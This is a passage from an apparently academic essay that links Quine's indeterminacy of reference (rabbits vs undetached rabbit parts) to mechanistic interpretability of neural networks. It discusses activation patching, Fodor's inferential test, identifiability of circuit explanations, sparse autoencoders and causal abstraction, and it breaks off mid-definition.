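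The researcher then makes a second film that is identical up to frame 6, but in which a different rabbit comes out from behind the log. In that run m₇ is 1. Copying this value into the run on the first film raises the total from 1 to 2. A network that counted stages would instead add 1 for every frame with a rabbit in it, giving a total of 8 for both films, because each of those frames shows a new stage, whichever rabbit it belongs to.

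A network could use m₇ for more than counting. If the rabbit that went behind the log had a torn ear, a network that treats the emerging rabbit as the same one should predict a torn ear, even if that side of the head is turned away. Patching m₇ to 1 should remove that prediction. A state with this effect plays a role we associate with lasting things like rabbits, and it's hard to see what use a network would have for it if every frame brought an unrelated item.

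### Binding parts together

The toy network has one unit for each rabbit by design. Many actual vision networks divide a picture into small patches and keep a separate list of activations for each patch. This arrangement doesn't group the patches of one rabbit together, so the network has to group them itself to count rabbits. Psychologists call this binding.

White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, thinks that binding in human vision bears directly on Quine's example. Separate brain regions process many of an object's features, and attention is central to joining them into the perception of one thing at one place. How someone attends therefore affects whether they see the parts or stages of a rabbit as components of one enduring individual. When a person looks at a rabbit's nose, their attention has usually just rested on the neighbouring parts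 or spread to them, so they see the nose as part of a larger, lasting animal. White compares this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as facing either of two ways depending on how they attend to it.

White's theory is about conscious experience, but a researcher could look for binding in a network without taking a position on that. Let hₐ and h_b be the activations for two patches. A probe for binding computes a score

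s = hₐᵀ M h_b

where M is a table of weights that training adjusts until s is high for two patches of the same rabbit and low for patches of different rabbits. In the picture with eight dots there are 28 pairs of dots. Twelve pairs lie on one rabbit (six on each), and sixteen pairs have a dot on either animal, so a perfect probe accepts 12 pairs out of 28. A researcher who has found the directions that carry this information could also alter them for one ear of the right-hand rabbit, so that it now goes with the left-hand one. If later layers use the information, the network should still count two rabbits, but it should report five dots on the left and three on the right.

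This would be good evidence that the network groups patches by animal. The relation it uses can't be *is the same part as*, because no two dots are on the same part, so a probe for that relation would accept none of the 28 pairs. But the labels can't distinguish being the same rabbit from being parts of the same rabbit, because the instructions "Mark the pairs that show the same rabbit" and "Mark the pairs that show parts belonging to the same rabbit" produce the same twelve marks. Quine's rival translator gave the second reading to the native expression that the linguist took to mean "the same".

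The comparison with the Necker cube has a similar weakness. The two ways of seeing the drawing correspond to two different positions of a cube, and someone with a wire cube and a lamp could check which position it is in. A rabbit and its joined parts are present together however one attends to them. The cube therefore shows that attention can select between different scenes, but the rabbit case requires selecting between two contents in the same scene.

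### Thomson and Weisberg on tracking systems

Eric Thomson, writing as a neuroscientist, proposed a test of this general kind in the comments on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post by Gualtiero. The post asked whether philosophers had failed to explain mental content in terms of causes, information and biological function. Frances Egan replied that the relations they proposed hold between mental states and cows, but hold equally between mental states and cow stages or undetached cow parts.

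Thomson answers that the visual system already makes assumptions about how the world divides into objects. A tilted penny looks like a round disc at an angle, although it could be an oval seen face on, and it doesn't look like two undetached halves. If the visual system has a mechanism that assigns an index to each object it follows, an idea Thomson credits to Pylyshyn, researchers could monitor that mechanism and see whether it treats the penny as one thing or two. He also mentions simultanagnosia, a disorder in which people see only one object at a time. Whether such a patient sees the hubcap, the car or the traffic is a clue to what the visual system treats as an object.

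Josh Weisberg doubted that this solves Quine's problem. He asked how the visual system would distinguish rabbits from collections of undetached rabbit parts or from stages of rabbithood, since these distinctions seemed to him finer than those vision provides.

In reply, Thomson endorsed an appeal by another commenter, Dan Ryder, to what evolution selected the system to track, and made two main points of his own. First, he asked whether you would notice if someone swapped your perception of a rabbit for a perception of undetached rabbit parts. If not, perhaps perception has no content fine enough to distinguish them, and the problem arises only for concepts. Second, he described the tracking test in more detail, as a proposed experiment. A node in the system would become active only when there is a single object to follow. Researchers would show films in which rabbit parts come together and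 pull apart. Thomson predicted that two nodes would be active when the parts are apart and one when they are together, matching the number of objects people say, in English, that they see. He offered this as a hypothesis for further research to refine or refute.

Suppose the experiment turned out as he hoped, and one active node became two when a body in a film came apart into two pieces. If each node followed one piece, two nodes would have been active throughout, because there are two pieces before the separation as well as after it. The result therefore counts against the hypothesis that nodes follow single parts. But Weisberg had asked about *collections* of undetached parts. If a node follows a collection of parts for as long as they stay joined, one node should be active before the separation and two after it, which the rabbit hypothesis also predicts.

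Thomson believed his two replies were consistent but was not sure. They seem to conflict. If perception has no content fine enough to tell rabbits from joined rabbit parts, a node in the perceptual system can't represent one rather than the other. Monitoring the node can then show at most that it doesn't track ears, though that would still be worth knowing.

### Reading "same" as "belonging to the same rabbit"

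Quine's reply to the counting experiment starts from the fact that a count depends on what one treats as the same thing. Let F be a kind of thing and S a relation that holds between two Fs when they count as the same. The number of Fs, counted by S, is the largest number of Fs one can pick so that no two are related by S.

If F is *rabbit* and S is identity, the count for the picture with two rabbits is 2. If F is *dotted rabbit part* and S is identity, the count is 8. If F is *dotted rabbit part* and S is *belongs to the same rabbit as*, the count is 2 again, because an ear from the left-hand rabbit and a tail from the right-hand one belong to different rabbits, but any third part belongs to the same rabbit as one of them.

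| Reading of output A | Two rabbits | r₂ patched out | One rabbit, r₂ patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits, counted by identity | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dotted parts, counted by identity | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Dotted parts, counted by *belongs to the same rabbit as* | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The patches rule out the middle reading but don't favor either of the other two. The same thing happens with the film. If the network counts rabbit stages, and two stages count as the same when they belong to the same rabbit, the count for the first film is 1 and patching m₇ changes it to 2. The torn ear also fits this reading, since stages of the same rabbit tend to have the same ears.

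The third reading doesn't need output A to check whether two parts belong to the same rabbit. Output A just adds two numbers, and the previous layer has already grouped the parts, since r₂ = min(1, p₅ + p₆ + p₇ + p₈) turns one or more dots on the right into a single 1. A rival interpreter can say that r₂ means *there is at least one dotted rabbit part on the right*, which is a fairly natural reading of the formula.

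However, the rival interpretation has to be applied consistently everywhere else. If later layers use r₂ to estimate that something weighs two kilos, that estimate would be false of an ear, so "weighs two kilos" has to become "belongs to a rabbit that weighs two kilos". Likewise, "hops" has to become "belongs to a rabbit that hops". Opponents of Quine will look for a sentence, or a state in a network, that can't be reinterpreted this way.

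Wilcock (2001), in *The Naturalization of Intentionality*, a doctoral dissertation, treats the search for such a sentence as the strongest objection to Quine and argues that it must fail. Quine called the words that a language uses to pick out and count things, such as plurals, numerals and "the same", its apparatus of individuation. Wilcock reinterprets this apparatus, and especially the quantifiers (words like "some" and "every"), in such a way that every whole sentence keeps the truth value it has on the ordinary interpretation. He denies that the result makes rabbits unreal, because the objects that the ordinary interpretation talks about are also among those that the deviant one talks about. If the method works for a whole human language, a network that only counts and tracks is unlikely to defeat it. (A general proof of this kind also exists for explanations of networks, as a later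 section describes.)

So the experiment shows less than hoped, but it does constrain rival interpretations. Anyone who relabels r₂ must now relabel the counter too, whereas before they could leave the rest of the network alone. Suppose the network uses the same counter for marbles, clouds and rabbits. It is then simpler to read the counter as plain counting in all three cases than as plain counting for marbles and counting by *belongs to the same rabbit as* for rabbits. This seems a good reason to prefer the ordinary reading, but it relies on a preference for uniform interpretations, which one could have had before patching anything.

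### Fodor's test

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to do better by using a thinker's inferences. On his informational theory of content, as *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020) explains it, a mental symbol such as DOG carries information about dogs if it is a law of nature that dogs cause the symbol to occur. Fodor thought that thinking is computation over such symbols, and that this computation depends only on their form, not their meaning. In that respect, his thinker is like a neural network, whose later layers receive only numbers.

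The theory can't separate *rabbit* from *undetached rabbit part*, since any law that connects rabbits with a symbol also connects undetached rabbit parts with it. In the third chapter of *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor proposed to add a small amount of inference. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, retell his test, which he set out for triangles, in terms of rabbits. Take a third kind of thing, the front half of a rabbit, and ask whether the thinker would ever accept

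A is a rabbit and a front half of a rabbit.

If "rabbit" and "front half of a rabbit" have their usual English meanings, the thinker will always reject the sentence, because no rabbit is the front half of a rabbit. But if "rabbit" means *rabbit part* and "front half of a rabbit" means *part of the front half of a rabbit*, the thinker will accept the sentence when A is a rabbit's nose, because the nose is both. The two hypotheses therefore predict different behaviour, even though rabbits and rabbit parts always occur together.

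A researcher could try this on a network that labels regions of a picture. She would take a region already labeled "rabbit", copy in the state for "front half of a rabbit" from another run, and check whether later layers keep both labels or drop one. But if the two labels never occur together in normal runs, the result may be an accident of the network's training, and the dormant-pathway objection applies again.

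The test doesn't rule out rabbit stages, because a momentary stage of a whole rabbit is never a momentary stage of a front half. Each rival needs its own partner phrase. For stages, one could use "the first half of a rabbit's life", because a rabbit is not the first half of a rabbit's life but a stage can be part of one. The test also gives the wrong result for some nouns. The first half of a stretch of road is itself a stretch of road, so people accept the corresponding sentence about roads even though they don't mean *part of a stretch of road*, a phrase that also applies to every kerbstone.

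The rival can also reinterpret "and" so that "A is F and G" means that the F to which A belongs is the same thing as the G to which A belongs. The test sentence is then false of the nose, as it should be, because the rabbit the nose belongs to is not the same thing as the front half it belongs to. Ordinary sentences still get the right truth values. For example, "A is a rabbit and a white animal" is true of a white rabbit's nose, because the rabbit it belongs to is the white animal it belongs to.

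### Ray, Gates and the replies

Fodor's critics disagreed about why the proposal fails. Ray (1997), in *Fodor and the Inscrutability Problem*, used three counterexamples to argue that inferential dispositions cannot determine content in the way Fodor proposed. Gates (1996), in *The price of information*, objected more broadly that no popular causal, law-based or informational theory of content can solve the gavagai problem, and that this failure leads to absurd conclusions about the world outside the mind, not about one's own mental life. He concluded that each repair he examined takes the theories' supporters further from their goal of explaining meaning in terms that don't already involve meaning. In the discussion of Gualtiero's post, Daniel Weiskopf recalls that Fodor's chapter was a response to Gates's dissertation, and thinks Gates has made a good case against Fodor's solution and most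 plausible variants of it.

Gates's complaint applies to using downstream role as a test. The test works only if the researcher already knows that one state means "and" and another means "front half of a rabbit". Those are claims about content, and someone who questions what "rabbit" means can question them for the same reasons.

Wakefield (2003), in *Fodor on Inscrutability*, argued that Fodor's proposal survives the objections of Ray and Gates if it is taken to be about Mentalese, the inner language in which Fodor believed we think, but that it fails for other reasons. One is that Fodor assumed, without good grounds, that the predicates of the language under study are ontologically homogeneous, meaning roughly that they all apply to the same sort of thing. Suppose that in someone's thought "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts while "front half of a rabbit" applies to stages of front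 halves. An undetached part such as a nose lasts for years and a stage lasts for a moment, so nothing is both, and the person will always reject Fodor's sentence, just as someone who means rabbits would. Wakefield also found problems in the use of predicate conjunction to resolve ambiguity, and concluded that this kind of theory still had no answer to Quine.

Brook and Stainton's objection is the most useful one for anyone who wants to read content off a network. They grant that "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" differ in the inferences they support. But "rabbit" also differs in this way from "instance of rabbithood", and the two differences are not the same. They ask what makes one pattern of inference the mark of *part* and another the mark of *rabbithood*. Fodor had said that some mechanism must keep content and computation matched, much as the police, by arresting counterfeiters,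 keep what looks like a dollar bill matched with what is one. For the rabbit cases, Brook and Stainton find neither such a mechanism nor an argument that none is needed. That leaves only a rule for transforming uninterpreted symbols, and they see no reason why a thinker's refusal to combine two symbols should track whether two things can be the same thing.

Patching measures this sort of thing. It can show that a later unit switches off when two earlier ones are both on. Whether that amounts to *these can't be true of the same object* depends on what the units stand for. Brook and Stainton add that it is hard to rely on part of a concept's inferential role without bringing in the rest. Fodor would have to separate the sentences a thinker rejects because of their logical form from those the thinker rejects because of evidence about rabbits. According to Jacob, Fodor took from Quine the view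 that there are no purely semantic connections between concepts, so that a person can have the concept of two without that of a prime number. That view makes it awkward for Fodor to say that the relation between "rabbit" and "front half of a rabbit" helps to fix what either means.

Their own solution does not use inference. They argue that a rabbit has different causal powers from an undetached rabbit part, and that if the rabbit's powers keep the symbol correlated with rabbits, the symbol means *rabbit*. This works against single parts, since an ear can't hop or cast a rabbit-shaped shadow. White, by contrast, holds that rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached parts affect our sense organs equally, so a purely causal theory gives no basis for choosing between them. White seems to be right about all of a rabbit's parts taken together while still joined, because they cast the same shadow as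 the rabbit and nobody can remove them without removing it.

### Two phrases in a language model

As with feature labels, language models differ from image networks here because a text can contain the word "rabbit" without the phrase "undetached rabbit part". A researcher can therefore look for features that respond to only one of the two, compare the features' effects, and expect clear results.

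Patching can show that "rabbits" and "dotted parts" affect a model's later computation differently. Suppose a model reads, "Two rabbits sit on the lawn, and each has four dotted parts. The number of rabbits is", and answers 2. A second version ends with "The number of dotted parts is", and the model answers 8. The researcher copies the activations at the last noun from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from 2 to 8, those activations determine what the model counts. The researcher could also run Fodor's test by asking the model whether anything is both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit. A capable model would presumably say no, as the people who wrote its training text would.

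This shows that the model's use of the two phrases differs as English usage does, but it doesn't settle what either phrase refers to, because the reinterpretation works on English too. "Rabbit" can apply to rabbit parts, with parts of the same rabbit counted as one, and "dotted part" to dotted parts counted one by one, and the answers are still 2 and 8. A sentence that mentions both, like "no rabbit is an undetached rabbit part", is harder to reinterpret because the rival interpretation must also change the meaning of "is". If Wilcock's argument is correct, such a reinterpretation always exists, so even if a model agreed with English speakers about every sentence, the researcher could not use any sentence to refute the rival interpretation.

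Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, draws a more positive conclusion from interventions. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. When they amplified the feature, the model's answers turned towards the bridge. Rhee argues that a correlation between a feature and a topic may reflect only a label an investigator chose, whereas a feature that changes the output when amplified is part of the computation. Rhee takes this as a strong reason to say that language models have reference "in their own machine-specific sense".

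Rhee denies that models refer as people do and calls their reference derivative. Things in the world affect what people do and say, what people say ends up in training data, and training turns patterns in that data into weights. Rhee explains reference through a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections that lets speakers converge on the same thing, rather than as a link between one word and one object. The bridge feature is evidence that a model can treat a name of several words as one unit with such a profile. Rhee also cites work on "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an earlier language model, in which researchers found units that contribute to stating a particular fact. A fact such as Paris being the capital of France can be worded in many ways, and Rhee argues that a model that handles them all must rely on more than a fixed string of words.

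Rhee is right that steering shows more than a label does, but steering alone doesn't establish reference. On this account, a model's words refer because they descend from human uses of those words. They would refer even if nobody had found a feature to amplify, just as, in Rhee's comparison, the words in a book have meaning even though the book understands nothing. Steering shows that a particular internal state carries the profile, but it can't show what the profile is a profile of, because the model inherits that from human speakers, and Quine's question was already about human speakers.

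The contrasts Rhee uses to illustrate profiles are also ones that a model can learn from text. People write different things about Paris in France and Paris in Texas, so a model can learn to distinguish them. It can likewise learn that the Golden Gate Bridge is one bridge with two towers. Amplifying the bridge feature might make the model describe itself as a bridge and mention the towers, the cables and the bay. Someone who thinks the feature represents all the parts of the bridge, still joined, would predict the same description.

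## Why one network admits many mechanistic explanations

We knew the formulas for the counting network and the triangle network, so we could check what each patch showed. For a trained network, researchers have only the weights and must infer the mechanism from activations and patches. Several mechanisms may fit that evidence equally well, in which case researchers can't yet say what a state does, let alone what it represents.

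### Identifiability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single value for each of its unknown quantities. Suppose y = a × b × x, and y is always 6x in the data. Then a × b must be 6, but a = 2 and b = 3 fit as well as a = 1 and b = 6, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish the two pairs.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mechanistic explanations. A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. A method makes explanations identifiable if only one explanation of a given behaviour meets the method's standards. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different units.

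Some researchers first search for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what each unit in it does. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for units whose states match its variables. Their standard is that the algorithm should be a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that its variables map to parts of the network so that changing a variable and patching the corresponding part lead to the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network gives the answer predicted from the algorithm.

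### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues chose XOR, a task small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute it, then searched the network in both ways.

1. They removed units and connections in every possible combination and ran what remained. In 85 cases, the remaining circuit still computed XOR perfectly.
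2. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
3. Separately, they took two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, after discarding mappings that were special cases of others. Both algorithms had perfect mappings.

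The total of 45,543 is a conservative count because the researchers required each gate to sit in a single unit and ignored interpretations that differ only by swapping a unit's 0 and 1.

Such readings can conflict. For example, Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit from another of their XOR networks. In twelve of them, one first-layer unit is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and the other is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The second layer also has two units, here called u and v, and the listed boundaries between 0 and 1 imply that each has three activation levels.

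| Inputs | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | middle | middle | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | low | high | 1 |
| Both 1 | high | low | 0 |

On one reading, u counts as 0 when it is low and as 1 otherwise, the output is the opposite of u, and v plays no part. On another, v counts as 1 only when it is high, the output copies v, and u plays no part. Both readings give the right answer for all four pairs of inputs.

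A patch could show that at least one of the two readings is wrong. One could run the circuit with both inputs at 0, but set u to the low value it has when exactly one input is 1. The output should become 1 if it depends only on u, and stay 0 if it depends only on v. If it falls between 0 and 1, both readings are too simple. Both met the standard because the standard only required each unit to match its proposed gate for activations that real inputs produce.

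Rival explanations also remained under standards that include patching, since all 159 mappings had passed a patching test. But each mapping is tested only by patching the units it names. A mapping that uses u and one that uses v can therefore both pass, even though together they don't show how the two units combine.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues raised the number of units in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

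Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. With three units in each hidden layer, the counts fell as the researchers trained the network on more logic gates at once, up to four, and then stopped changing significantly. A network trained on more tasks probably has less spare capacity for rival explanations. Large language models perform many tasks, which gives some reason to hope that they admit fewer explanations, but they are also far larger. In a network that was larger than the logic-gate ones and distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

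### Maps without limits

These experiments used simple mappings, in which each variable of an algorithm matched a few units. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the dispute over dormant pathways, lets a variable match a direction in a layer. It expresses the layer's activations along new axes, replaces the value on one axis with the value from another run, and converts the result back. This map is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

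They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images. Every input must produce a different pattern of activations in every layer, and every layer must have some pattern that leads to each output. The network also needs enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

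This is possible because the map can act like a huge lookup table. Each pattern of activations identifies the input that produced it, so the map can compute whatever variable the algorithm requires and store it on one of the new axes. After a patch, the map can convert the altered values into a pattern that makes the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. If the ear network from the section on triangles met the conditions, it would count as implementing the outline algorithm, and every patch through the map would give the answer that algorithm predicts.

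The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In one task, the network saw two pairs of items and had to say whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the match with the expected algorithms was good in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so that pattern disappeared. A non-linear map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. Training can fail, though. For an algorithm that copies the first item, accuracy stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to maps that were too small.

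They then tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the name that is not repeated. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver, whose name is repeated, was the first or second person mentioned. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out sentences even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With more training, simpler maps became good enough, but linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

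These results raise the same problem as powerful probes, which can compute a property themselves. They do not discredit causal abstraction with linear maps, because the theorem does not apply to such maps. But a researcher who insists on linear maps is assuming that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained on symbol sequences do so. The assumption is therefore reasonable for now, but a method restricted to linear maps is a poor way to discover that it is false, since the method can only find what is linear.

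### Dictionaries of features

The same problem arises at an earlier stage with sparse autoencoders, because people build explanations from the items in an autoencoder's dictionary. A calculation shows why more than one dictionary can be correct. Suppose every picture shows one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. Each colour and each shape adds its own vector of length 1 to a layer's activations, and all 20 vectors are at right angles to one another.

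A dictionary of 20 items can rebuild the activations for a red square from the items *red* and *square*, each with the number 1. A dictionary of 100 items has room for one item per combination, so it can use *red square* alone, with the number √2 (about 1.41). As in the earlier example with two units, the training formula favours the single item. If two researchers differed only in the dictionary size they chose, one would report that the network has features for colours and shapes, and the other that it has features for coloured shapes.

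Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every dictionary depends on theoretical assumptions. Using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that features are linear and that few are active at a time. Particular designs add further assumptions, such as that a feature is rarely both weak and important. Korznikov and colleagues showed with their restricted dictionaries that label scores don't determine which dictionary is right either.

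The two dictionaries in the example conflict less than they seem to, since the direction for *red square* lies halfway between the other two directions. Patching can also help choose between them. If later layers respond to the colour direction in the same way whatever the shape, the shorter dictionary better describes how the network uses the layer.

### Chance findings and analysts' choices

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown, but it had tested many spots without correcting for how many would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple probe of the model's activations classified the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better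 than chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four faults that people tend to lump together:

- The result varies with the sample or the random seed.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The researcher has measured one thing and made a claim about another.

Corrections for chance and comparisons with randomised networks help with the first and last of these, but not with rival explanations that fit equally well.

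Rival explanations of this kind arise in two ways. Probes and sparse autoencoders allow too many kinds of explanation. Restricting the kinds allowed solves this, for example by limiting the power of the probe. Patching and circuit searches produce rivals when a network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, as in the earlier network where either the colour unit or the shape unit was enough for the answer A. The solution there is more interventions that test the point in dispute.

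A circuit search also involves many decisions, such as what to replace a removed component with and how to score the result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much these decisions matter, with the analysis plan fixed in advance. Mahale took options for seven of them from published software and combined them in 15,840 ways to analyse how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name. A fixed rule summarised each resulting circuit by its size and the layers it mainly used. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit to describe, and two of their summaries, picked at random, differed 73.2% of the time.

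The most common statement put the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common put it in the late layers. Differences in circuit size account for some of the disagreement. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed, against 38% for randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore did better than chance, but not well enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same explanation.

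The study covers one old model and one task, has a single author, and doesn't show that thousands of explanations are equally good. About a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and some of those must be poor explanations by any standard. The study does show that reasonable choices lead to different answers. Different answers can also pass the same test perfectly, as the XOR experiments show, and that separate problem is harder to fix.

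### Two explanations of group multiplication

Researchers explained the same kind of network in two ways, and others later compared the explanations in detail. The network has one hidden layer and learns to combine shuffles of five cards. There are 120 such shuffles, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and they call this way of combining its members multiplication. The network receives two shuffles as arbitrary labels and must identify the single shuffle that has the same effect as the two together.

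Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network uses matrices. One can write each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In their account, the network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and picks the shuffle whose matrix best fits the product.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and "came to completely different conclusions". They found that each unit sorts shuffles into cosets, which in the simplest case are sets of shuffles that all move a given card to the same place.

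One of their example units helps check whether two shuffles together move the card from place 5 to place 1. Let j be the place to which the first shuffle moves the card from place 5, and let k be the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 1. The combined shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k. The unit receives 2j − 6 from the first shuffle and 6 − 2k from the second, which add up to 2(j − k). Because the unit turns negative sums into zero, the network needs a second unit that receives 2(k − j) to detect when j is less than k. If either unit is active, the network raises its scores for the shuffles that don't move the card from place 5 to place 1. Other pairs of places work the same way, and the 25 pairs together determine a single shuffle.

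The same unit also fits the description in terms of matrices. The first shuffle's matrix is a table of five rows and five columns, with a 1 in row r and column c if the shuffle moves the card from place c to place r, and 0 elsewhere. The fifth column therefore shows where the card from place 5 goes. The unit's input from this shuffle is the sum of that column's entries, weighted by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 from top to bottom. This input is a weighted sum of matrix entries and depends only on where one card goes, so the *matrix* and *coset* descriptions both fit the same function.

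Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both properties in every network they examined in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They proved that neither property implies the other, but that together they are equivalent to a third. A shuffle can act on a small set of points in space by moving each to another's position. A unit's input from a shuffle measures how far one of these points ends up along a fixed direction.

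The earlier researchers had described the same unit inputs in two ways, but they disagreed about how the units combine to give an answer. The matrix account did not explain how units that only add numbers and replace negative ones with zero can multiply two matrices. The coset account did not specify which of many possible values the units use to cancel each other, or what the output weights should be. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues filled these gaps with a formula that sums over all pairs of points.

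They tested each explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network faster than trying every input. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of 100 networks. Their own explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest, and its program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for trying every input. It also explained why networks learn one kind of four-by-four table much more often than another. The more common kind needs only 25 units for a complete set of pairs, while the other needs 100.

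Patching had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account with interventions, but when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these on a network that the account could not fit, the results again seemed to support it. Failing to prove a guarantee from an explanation doesn't refute the explanation either, since it may have been translated badly into a program. The newer account is still the best supported for the networks it covers, though nobody has fully explained the other half.

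### Rival algorithms and rival contents

In all these cases, the rival explanations were algorithms or parts of algorithms. Two algorithms that really differ will predict different results for some intervention, even if they give the same output for every input. The two readings of the XOR circuit, for example, predicted different results for a patch to u. Stricter standards can therefore reduce the number of rivals, though perhaps not to one. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough, because one extra unit is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving any component out.

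Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more confident that there is an explanation to find. They think that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This would exclude a circuit that only gives the right outputs. But researchers would still have to choose a map between steps and activations, and that choice is what allowed the lookup tables.

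Choosing between rival contents is a separate problem from choosing between algorithms. Suppose the XOR network takes its inputs from two cameras, each of which sends 1 when it has a rabbit in view, and outputs 1 when exactly one camera does. If we replace "rabbit" with "undetached rabbit part" in this description, the gates, the units and the result of every patch stay the same, because the algorithm is the same. Eliminating all but one of the 45,543 readings would therefore not help a researcher choose between the two contents.

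Current standards for representation don't settle the choice either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three from Harding. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the state can misrepresent, so that copying it into another run makes the network mistake the input for one that has the property. The unit for the left-hand camera meets all three standards for both *a rabbit is in view* and *an undetached rabbit part is in view*, since a patch that makes the network wrong about one makes it wrong about the other.

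Physics has similar pairs of theories. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but predict the same results in every experiment. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, and most feel no need to ask which is true.

### Whether uniqueness matters

Many researchers take the same attitude to neural networks. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network for a stated purpose, so several explanations can be good at once. Méloux and colleagues describe this view, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends it. Méloux and colleagues also apply it to the dispute over dormant pathways, where a direction that changes the model's answers as predicted is useful for control even if the model normally uses a different one.

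The pragmatic reply works less well for algorithms than it may seem, because two explanations that agree on every test so far can imply different interventions in the next case. An engineer who wants to change the XOR circuit's answer would alter u under one explanation and v under the other, and may learn only afterwards which was right.

The reply is much stronger for rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. Whichever the camera units represent, the engineer would switch off the same unit to stop the reports and expect the same result. Someone who wants only prediction and control therefore has no reason to choose between the two contents. Anyone who wants to know what the network represents does have a reason, but will need evidence other than the network's response to interventions.

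## Relabelling that no intervention can detect

The two-camera network in the previous section outputs 1 when exactly one camera has a rabbit in view. Describing it in terms of undetached rabbit parts changed none of its gates and none of the patching results. The same is true of every network and every explanation of one. The short proof requires an exact definition of causal abstraction, the standard many researchers use to judge whether an algorithm fits a network.

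### When an algorithm fits a network

Suppose a researcher proposes an algorithm with several variables, some of which are inputs. Every other variable j has a mechanism f_j, a rule that computes its value from the variables it depends on. For each variable, the researcher picks out a part of the network, such as a group of units, and a map t_j that turns its activations into a value of the variable. The map might give 1 when a unit's activation is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

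The network has its own way of computing the activations of part j from those of earlier parts. Call it g_j, and let v stand for the earlier activations. Méloux and colleagues call the maps consistent if

t_j(g_j(v)) = f_j(t(v))

where t(v) is the list of values that the maps assign to v. On the left, the network computes and the researcher then translates the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, the researcher translates first and the algorithm computes. Both routes must lead to the same value.

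Causal abstraction extends this requirement to interventions. Take an input b, overwrite some parts of the network with activations x, and let the rest of the network run. Let N_k(b, x) be the activations that part k ends up with. Then do the same to the algorithm. Give it the translated input, set the matching variables to t(x), and let the remaining mechanisms run. Let A_k(b, t(x)) be the value that variable k ends up with. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

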